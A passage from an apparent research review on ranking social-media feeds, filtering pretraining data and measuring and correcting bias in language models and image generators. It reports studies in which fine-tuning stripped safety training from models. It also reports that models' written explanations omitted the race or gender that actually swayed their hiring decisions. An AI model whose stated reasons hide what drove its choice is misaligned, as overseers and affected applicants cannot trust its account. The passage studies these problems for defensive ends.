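Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small change. On a 100-degree scale, participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other party, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Taken alone, this narrowing just missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

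All five estimates are in the same direction, which makes the overall result more believable. But the differences between rankings could easily be chance, so the table can't show which ranking works best. The final survey came three to four months after the new rankings started, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on novelty. Fewer than half of the participants answered that survey, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between the treated and control groups.

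The new rankings may also work mainly on X. Among people who hadn't used X in the weeks before the experiment, the reduction was only 0.015 standard deviations and not statistically significant, though there may have been too few of them to detect an effect that small.

### What the new rankings cost

If platforms already rank for the most engagement, any other ranking should make people use them less. This mostly happened on Facebook. But under "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", people spent about 16% more time on X and about 7% less on Facebook. Under "Diverse Approval", they spent about 17% less time on X. The paper's average effects on time for all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two Uprank rankings, so the separate figures are safer to rely on.

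These figures cover only desktop use, which averaged about three minutes a day on X. They still suggest that X's own ranking didn't maximize the time people spent there, and that a platform can make its feed less hostile without losing users.

Users reported worse experiences under two of the rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, when asked questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. Stray and colleagues suggest that people disliked negative news, views that contradicted their own, or losing posts from accounts they followed. The last explanation seems incomplete because Diverse Approval also replaced posts with ones from unfamiliar sources and had no comparable effect.

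### A filter inside the ranking

Most of these rankings are more like filters than they first appear. A classifier evaluates one post at a time, as in an output filter. Piccardi and colleagues' system also has a cut-off, at four warning signs out of eight. It left hostile posts available further down the feed, but people saw 91% fewer of them, so the effect was close to that of deletion.

Reranking still has an advantage over blocking, because a harmless post that the classifier mislabels loses readers but stays on the platform. The operator can therefore act on weaker evidence. But reranking is still subject to the usual classifier errors. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly picked out long comments, and they never systematically validated the model that predicted approval from both parties.

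Ranking by predicted survey answers avoids much of this because the system doesn't have to interpret posts. It relies on users' judgment instead, and Milli and colleagues' simulation showed how partisan that judgment can be. Their best version ranked posts by what users wanted and used a judgment about hostility only to break ties.

### Do people believe fewer false claims?

None of the five rankings checks whether a post is true. A calm, personal, but false account of how a drug cured someone's stroke could score well for compassion and personal story, so a bridging ranking might move it up. An accurate but furious post about the drug's side effects might move down. Better feelings between parties might indirectly make people less willing to accept false claims that flatter their own side, but that would need to be tested separately.

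Stray and colleagues tested knowledge of the news by asking participants in each survey to mark five recent political headlines as true, false or unsure. The researchers had altered some of the headlines to make them false. In one false headline, the Supreme Court had agreed to restart President Biden's student debt plan.

None of the rankings significantly improved the scores. Across all five, the estimated effect was −0.024 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.07. For Add News, whose designers wanted to improve knowledge, the interval was from about −0.22 to 0.04. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least on this quiz.

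One result was in the wrong direction, with scores falling by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats. Democrats' scores didn't change significantly. The drop could be chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes across several groups, but a platform that plans to add news to its feed should still check for a similar drop.

The quiz also asked only about major news stories, so it may have missed the false claims that circulated in participants' own feeds. A better test would count the false posts each participant saw and ask whether they believed those claims. Researchers could in principle do the count, because the extension recorded 196 million items that participants saw.

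Even a good test might miss a useful effect if it averages over all users. Stray and colleagues point to evidence that most users rarely encounter misleading content. If 5% of users regularly saw a false claim, and a new ranking reduced belief in it by 10 percentage points among them, belief across all users would fall by only half a percentage point. Researchers should therefore recruit people who see a lot of false content.

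### When a boost backfires

A recommender learns from whatever it shows, so promoting good content can have effects the operator didn't intend. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case from a large Chinese short-video platform. In spring 2022 the platform tried to discourage late-night use by promoting short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed.

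Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen group of users. Each user received at most one boosted video. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

The treated group's late-night use rose 14.75% during the campaign. Eight weeks later, it was still 3.6% higher than the control group's. Luo and colleagues argue that the videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated. When people watched them, the system learned to show more entertainment. The share of recommendations devoted to games rose by about 4%, while the share for current affairs fell by more than 1%.

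These effects are surprisingly large for one extra video per person, and the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. The experiment also did not involve misinformation. But a platform that boosts reliable news or conciliatory posts faces the same problem, because users' reactions become training data. It should keep measuring effects after the boost ends, across the whole feed as well as for the content it promoted.

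### What if a whole platform changed?

The feed experiments changed what a few thousand people saw, but people who posted still competed for attention under the old ranking. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, hostile posts would get fewer views, and politicians, journalists and influencers might then write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects for this reason. They also point out that their extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

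This argument also limits what the 2020 experiments can show. Milli and colleagues note that ranking affects what people post, so even a chronological feed contains material written to rank well. Switching one person to a chronological feed doesn't change what other people post.

But creators might adapt to the classifier without becoming more constructive. If Stray and colleagues had kept their nuance classifier, people could have gained readers just by writing longer comments. A false story told in a warm, reasonable tone might also spread further than it does now. The small measured effects could therefore understate or overstate what a platform-wide change would achieve.

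Only a platform could properly test whether ranking for something other than engagement reduces divisive and misleading content. It could introduce a new ranking for everyone in some countries or language communities, keep the existing ranking in similar ones, and compare both what people post and how they feel. To learn about misinformation, it would also have to measure how many false claims people see and believe.

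## Does cleaning or rebalancing training data remove bias?

A recommender keeps learning from its users' reactions, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, which its developer can change before training starts. Changing the text works well for removing a narrow subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. There is much less evidence that it removes prejudice, and some filters leave groups less evenly represented than before.

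### How developers change the data

Developers can delete documents, change how much each one counts, rewrite them or add new ones.

Developers usually delete data with methods that need little computation, because a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found methods including lists of forbidden words, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites and "quality" classifiers that keep pages resembling Wikipedia or other respected sources. Recent reports tend to give few details, so outsiders often can't tell what a developer removed.

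Reweighting keeps every document but changes how much each one affects training. If a collection contains 900 biographies of men and 100 of women, giving each woman's biography a weight of 9 makes the two groups count equally. But the model still has only 100 biographies of women to learn from, and may memorise them.

Rewriting and adding text can provide examples the web lacks. In counterfactual augmentation, for instance, a program copies each sentence and swaps the group it mentions, so the data includes both "the nurse said she was tired" and "the nurse said he was tired".

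### Removing dangerous knowledge

Two studies from 2025 tested whether deleting training data removes dangerous technical knowledge from a model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

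The study also showed that it is hard to choose a filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written policy, was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when the researchers combined it with a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, and the smaller classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents.

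O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Their filter first searches each document for terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the word search flags, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

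The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it did not undo the effects of filtering.

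However, a filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore retrieve much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented models from using the abstracts to answer. But no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the relevant text in the prompt.

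Filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a test case and found that removing individual tokens weakened medical ability as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as using about 7,000 times less computing power would.

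### Why prejudice is harder to remove

Virology has its own vocabulary and appears in a small share of documents. A stereotype can come from thousands of harmless sentences that link a group with a trait or a job. Researchers measure such links with pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

In a hypothetical collection of a million sentences, 10,000 contain "nurse" and 100,000 contain "she". If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 1,000 sentences. They actually appear together in 4,000, four times as many, which gives a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 2. A filter would have to remove about 3,400 of those 4,000 sentences to bring the PMI down to zero. Those sentences need not be offensive, and the model would lose about a third of the sentences containing "nurse".

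Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that models learn stereotypes early. They used pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and counted how often a model gave the stereotype the higher probability. A rate of 50% means no overall preference. In one OLMo 2 model, this rate rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text.

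The study then compared 25 models trained on different collections of text. Removing Reddit posts brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the stereotype score on one test by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. In one case, a model trained on a mixture of two collections scored 63.5%, worse than models trained on each separately, which scored 61.0% and 61.9%.

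Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten smaller models that shared the same training data and differed only in their random starting point. The models' overall scores on one test spanned 3.9 points, about as much as the largest filtering effect above. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the span was 19 points. A developer who trains one model on filtered data and sees a small improvement therefore can't be sure the filter caused it.

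Training after pretraining changed the stereotypes little, and Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies must start in pretraining. But their evidence is stronger on where stereotypes come from than on how to remove them. None of the 25 collections was built to counter stereotypes, so a collection designed for that purpose might do better.

Evidence on targeted changes is not encouraging so far. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) cites research in which counterfactual augmentation often hid a model's bias instead of removing it, and had limited effect once the model had been fine-tuned for a particular task. Results also depend on the test. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any one training example, reduced stereotypes when models compared sentences,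 but not consistently when they wrote text. Yahia and colleagues' results also come from sentence comparisons, so they may not predict how fairly a chatbot answers.

### Teaching a model about harmful text

If deleting harmful text can't remove prejudice, a developer might try to teach the model what is wrong with that text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in four steps in *Safety Pretraining*.

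1. **Rating:** Classifiers trained on examples labelled by a GPT-4 model rate each web page from 0 (safe) to 5.
2. **Rewriting:** A language model rewrites pages with middling scores so that they explain the harm. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
3. **Refusals and moral lessons:** A language model turns the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. It then turns these dialogues into educational articles.
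4. **Warning markers:** The developers insert a special marker throughout unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, the system estimates how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the marker, and discards the riskiest half.

Researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. After standard safety training, almost all the models refused, whatever their pretraining data. Differences in compliance appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety.

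| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Safe and rewritten pages, refusals | 25.1% |
| Safe and rewritten pages, refusals, moral lessons | 23.0% |
| All of these, with warning markers and steering | 8.3% |

Deleting unsafe pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later addition helped, and the warning markers helped most. Timing also mattered, because adding the markers only during fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%. Maini and colleagues report no loss of performance on general tasks.

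These results support explaining harmful material in training data rather than removing it. But the test measured compliance with harmful requests, not unequal treatment. A model could refuse to write a racist joke and still give a woman worse career advice than a man with the same job.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the Safety Pretraining project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. They speculate that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, but not from picking up general tendencies such as toxicity. If they are right, filtering will probably do little about prejudice, which is also a tendency and needs no specialised knowledge.

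Adding text may also be more useful than deleting it for improving other kinds of behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which did not study prejudice, found that adding artificial documents to the training data improved how well models behaved as AI systems, with no clear need to filter the rest of the data.

### Can toxic data make a model easier to correct?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue that developers should sometimes keep toxic text in the training data. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal state. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap for a concept i as:

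entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

If toxicity is rare in the training data, the direction that represents it inside the model may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage other abilities too. In a tiny experimental model, adding more examples of a rare feature reduced its overlap with others.

The researchers next trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several corrections and scored the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were about minority groups.

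| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak activation editing | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong activation editing | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic when any of the four corrections was applied to both. Weak editing barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Strong editing brought its toxicity score to 2.6 but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. After activation editing, toxicity started to rise again when 4chan supplied more than 10% of the training data.

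However, the toxicity scores came from Perspective, which often misses hateful statements that avoid slurs, so a corrected model might have become politer without becoming less prejudiced. Adding toxic text is also riskier for a developer that publishes its model, because anyone who removes the correction gets the more toxic version.

### Whom the filters remove

Filters for toxic text can also remove training text about the people they are supposed to protect. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted mentions of named people. The table shows the share of mentions removed by two of them, a list of mostly sexual words and a quality filter that keeps pages similar to a collection of pages whose links were popular on Reddit. The study uses "postcolonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western ones.

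| Group | Removed by word list | Removed by quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3% | 44.6% |
| Postcolonial men | 1.6% | 42.6% |
| Western women | 4.2% | 33.1% |
| Postcolonial women | 3.0% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed women's names more often than men's, while both quality filters removed men's names more often. The quality filter in the table was a poor substitute for a safety filter because it kept 69% of the sentences that other methods had flagged as harmful.

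Filtering changes the overall gender balance less than one might expect from the removal rates. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. Based on the study's figures, their share works out to 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after the quality filter. Men's dominance of the original web pages is therefore a much bigger problem than the slight imbalance the word list added. Some removals may also be reasonable, since the occupation the safety filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

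Filtering may remove a larger share of the text about smaller groups. Stranisci and colleagues audited only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, one word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by pretraining filters. For example, they wanted to keep a passage explaining how to examine a wart, which a toxicity classifier had flagged.

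Neither study trained a model on the filtered text, so neither shows whether these losses make a model treat anyone worse. OpenAI had seen a filter skew an image model's output several years earlier.

### Restoring the balance in image generators

In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had removed sexual and violent images from the training data for DALL-E 2, its image generator. It found that a model trained on the filtered data produced more images of men and fewer of women. The filter had removed a larger share of the images of women, probably in part because the original data more often showed women in sexual contexts. In the captions of the remaining images, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" was 6% less frequent.

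OpenAI fixed this by reweighting the pictures that were left. The principle is:

weight = share in the original data / share in the filtered data

Suppose the original data contained 500 portraits of women and 500 of men, and the filter removed 14% of the women and 6% of the men, leaving 430 women and 470 men. Each portrait of a woman then gets a weight of about 1.05 and each portrait of a man about 0.96, so each group counts as 450 portraits. To set the weights without labeling every picture by gender, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish filtered from unfiltered data and used its estimates. This method can also correct for other things the filter made rarer.

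This reweighting corrects the bias added by filtering the training data, but not the bias that was already there. If 80% of the original pictures of chief executives showed men, about 80% of the reweighted ones will too. An output filter couldn't correct that imbalance either.

### Changing the balance after training

A developer can instead fine-tune a trained image generator for balance. One way is to generate many pictures of chief executives, use a classifier to predict each person's gender, and penalise the model for any gap between the share of women and a target share.

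Fine-tuning can produce a balance that the data lacked, and it costs much less than training a new model. But someone has to choose the target. For pictures of executives, the share of women could be half, or it could match the real proportion of female executives. The classifier also has to judge gender from appearance and will sometimes be wrong. And a model fine-tuned on pictures of executives and nurses may not produce more balanced pictures of farmers.

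In hidden prompt rewriting, software adds words such as "female" or "Black" to a request before passing it to the model. This leaves the model unchanged, so it also works with a rented one. But the user usually doesn't see the added words, and a crude rule will add them where they make no sense.

Suppose a rule adds one of four ethnicities at random to every request for a picture of a person. Requests for "a doctor" would produce a varied set of pictures, but roughly three-quarters of the pictures of "a German soldier in 1943" would be historically false.

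Google's Gemini produced errors of this kind in February 2024, including pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on the problem. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. "Tuning" could refer to fine-tuning, prompt rewriting or both, and either could cause the error. Reweighting to undo a filter's effects is less likely to cause it, because reweighting only restores the mix of people in the pictures before filtering.

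Adjusting for diversity made some of Gemini's pictures less accurate, but it doesn't always have that effect. A request for "a doctor" leaves the person's sex and race open, so a generator that nearly always draws a white man is also misleading. The rule for adjusting pictures has to distinguish such requests from ones about a particular time, place or person. A language model with some historical knowledge can often make that distinction from the prompt.

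Testers therefore need to check both open and historical requests. For open requests, they have to count people across many pictures, because chance can skew a handful. For historical requests, they should compare each picture with the known facts. A company that ran only the first test on a system like Gemini could have recorded the pictures of German soldiers as an improvement in diversity.

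## Do language models treat people equally, and which remedies hold up?

Testers can find an imbalance in pictures by counting the people from each group. Counting works less well for a language model that screens job applicants, because a group's lower acceptance rate could come from differences in education or experience. Paired audits avoid this problem by comparing applications that differ only in details that signal the applicant's group. These audits have found that language models often treat equally qualified people differently, though the favoured group varies with the model and the task. Telling the model to be fair helps only sometimes. Editing its internal state has worked better in tests so far, but requires access to that state.

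### Counting the pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 language models. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white American name and the other a distinctively Black American name. They showed the model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview.

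GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap in acceptance rates is:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

Pairs with matching answers add equally to both acceptance rates, so they don't affect the difference between them. If names had no effect, the other 1,396 pairs would split about 698 each way, and chance would rarely move either count by more than about 40. The actual counts are each 255 away from 698. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which human recruiters favoured white names by 1.6 points.

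A paired audit measures unequal treatment, not unequal results. A model that passes could still reject more people from one group, for example by favouring unpaid internships that fewer of them could afford. The gap can also understate how often decisions depend on names. If the 1,396 pairs had split evenly, the gap would have been zero even though the two names received different answers in each pair.

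Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name barely affected the factual sentences but sometimes changed the sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job. This made simulated hiring decisions less stable, though no group consistently gained. Auditors should therefore report how often the answer changes with the name, as well as the gap between groups.

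### Newer models lean the other way

Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four had no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. The table gives both gaps for five of the models, in percentage points.

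| Model | White names minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03† |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14† | +0.11† |

† marks gaps that are not statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and later brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with a gap in favour of white names of 2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. If post-training is the cause, it seems to have reduced the bias in some models and overcorrected it in others. Overcorrection is not a remedy, because rejecting an applicant for having a white name is as discriminatory as rejecting one for having a Black name.

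However, this cause is an inference from the audit, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and much else, and only one of them dates from 2023. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while its larger and slightly newer Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap, so size may matter too. A better test would be to run the same audit on one open model before and after each stage of post-training.

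### Hired more often, offered less

The newer models' preference for women may not extend to pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

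The results differ partly because the studies asked for different outputs. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on both hiring and pay, using the same résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average, with an overall gap of under 3 cents per dollar. The same model can therefore favour women in hiring and men in pay. Training may have steered models away from discriminating against women in hiring, while their salary estimates still draw on texts that reflect existing pay gaps, but neither study tested this.

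These results also make it less clear that there has been a reversal since 2023. Gerszberg and colleagues found a general preference for hiring women in models from 2023 and early 2024, including three versions of Llama 2, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may not have been typical of its generation. Model age could still explain part of the disagreement over pay, because Keita and colleagues used mostly older models.

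Gao and colleagues changed only names, while Keita and colleagues also changed pronouns and the words describing the applicant. In one case, they described the woman as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". The researchers separated these influences by giving 300 résumés every combination of male or female name and pronouns with male-coded or female-coded wording. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

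| Model | Male name and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.4%† | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

† marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

For GPT-4o mini, the wording accounts for the whole gap. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so a gap due to wording is not clearly unequal treatment. It can still produce unequal results if applicants or their referees describe men and women differently. In the senior expert role, only Llama gave significantly higher estimates for male names and pronouns, but male-coded wording raised the estimate in all four models.

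The wording of a job advertisement also affects how models treat candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models and explicitly stated each candidate's sex or race. When an advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", the models recommended the job less strongly to women than to equally qualified men. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. In Gao and colleagues' test, most newer models favoured the groups that these biases disadvantage. An employer therefore has to audit its own model with its own advertisements and questions. The class action against Workday over its screening software is a further, legal reason to do so.

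### Taking names off résumés

The simplest remedy is to delete the name, but other details can reveal the same information, as with the university applications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and inferred sex mostly from activities and hobbies.

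These details also affected the results. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did better than those with Indian or Malay ones. When models compared each version with the original résumé, the best-treated group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's.

Some of this could reflect judgments about skill, since a robotics club may suggest technical ability. But when only the stated languages differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models the researchers checked, although no job required a particular language. The researchers chose stereotypical markers that people would recognise, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less.

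An employer could also delete hobbies and languages, but languages are relevant to some jobs and education to most. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that naming a college can be enough to cause bias. They added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but a correction aimed only at race removed most of the gap, which suggests that race was a large part of the reason.

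### Telling the model to be fair

Karvonen and Marks also tested four anti-bias instructions, including a reminder of discrimination law and a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests, these brought the gaps close to zero. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, even with the anti-bias instructions still in place. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

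Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black and female applicants. The bias remained even after the researchers removed phrases praising diversity from Meta's text. So an instruction can pass a developer's test and then fail when an employer adds ordinary information about itself.

Asking for reasons isn't a dependable remedy either. It removed the racial gap in the three commercial models under Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. In Tan and colleagues' comparisons, asking for a short explanation increased the average gap between groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points, though some models improved and the overall change could be due to chance. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking for reasons nor invoking diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons did make the models up to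 40% less likely to hire anyone.

The models' explanations also did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases. A filter that checks explanations separately could therefore pass each one, as it could each of the employer's rejection letters.

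### Unlearning stereotypes

A developer can also retrain the model. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of correcting gender stereotypes about money. One question asked who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. On average, Llama 3.1 assigned a probability of 78% to the stereotypical answer to such questions and 22% to the other.

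| Method | Gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap, Gemma 2 2B | Gap, Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56 | 61 | 42 |
| Self-debiasing while answering | 41 | 41 | 37 |
| Preference training | 51 | 53 | 38 |
| Plain unlearning | 39 | 100, reversed | 98, reversed |
| Balanced unlearning | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Preference training was meant to teach the models to prefer the answer that went against the stereotype, but it had little effect in this experiment. The experiment was small, so it does not show how much preference training contributes to the behaviour of commercial models. Plain unlearning makes the stereotypical answer less likely and the other more likely, with nothing to stop it once the two are equally likely. In Gemma and Phi, it produced an almost total bias in the opposite direction.

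The balanced method, called fairness-aware concept unlearning, adds a penalty for any difference between the two answers:

quantity to minimise = −λ₁ × loss on stereotype + λ₂ × loss on alternative + λ₃ × (difference in probability)² + λ₄ × drift

The minus sign makes training lower the probability of the stereotypical answer. If training goes too far, the penalty on the difference between the probabilities pulls them back together. Drift measures how far the model's answers to neutral prompts have moved from the original model's, and the four λ values weight the parts. The models predicted ordinary text about as well after training as before.

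The effect on decisions was much smaller. The researchers trained the models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. After unlearning, Llama's equalized-odds gap between men and women fell only from 30 to 28 points, with no loss of accuracy. On a small set of German credit records, its gap rose from 13 to 24 points. Unlearning improved fairness in 23 of 27 comparisons across models, datasets and measures, but a model that gives balanced answers about stereotypes can still make unequal decisions.

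### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks' own correction is a form of activation editing. Activations are long lists of numbers that a language model updates layer by layer as it processes a text. If some pattern in those numbers distinguishes applicants with white names from those with Black names, removing the pattern should prevent it from affecting the answer. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model short scenarios that differ only in the person's race or sex, and average the activations for each group.
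2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups. The researchers also adjust for how much each number normally varies.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction, at every layer and every token.

For one trait, the formula for the last step is:

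v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, v′ is the edited one, u is the direction as a vector of length 1, and b is the midpoint. The dot product v · u gives the activation's position along the direction.

Suppose activations contained only two numbers, with an average of (5, 5) for white names and (2, 1) for Black names. Without the adjustment for normal variation, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The white average's position along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and the Black average's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the midpoint b is 4.5.

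Suppose a résumé with a white name produces the activation (6, 3), whose position is 6, and the same résumé with a Black name produces (4.2, 0.6), whose position is 3. The edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the first and adds it to the second. Both become (5.1, 1.8), so the model can't treat the two versions differently. The edit doesn't change differences at right angles to u, which might represent experience or skills. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and names affect them in more than one way, so some bias can remain.

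Editing the four open models reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. The directions used for the edit came from invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on bias caused by college affiliations. This is an advantage over an instruction, whose effect can disappear when the surrounding text changes.

The researchers measured the loss of general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

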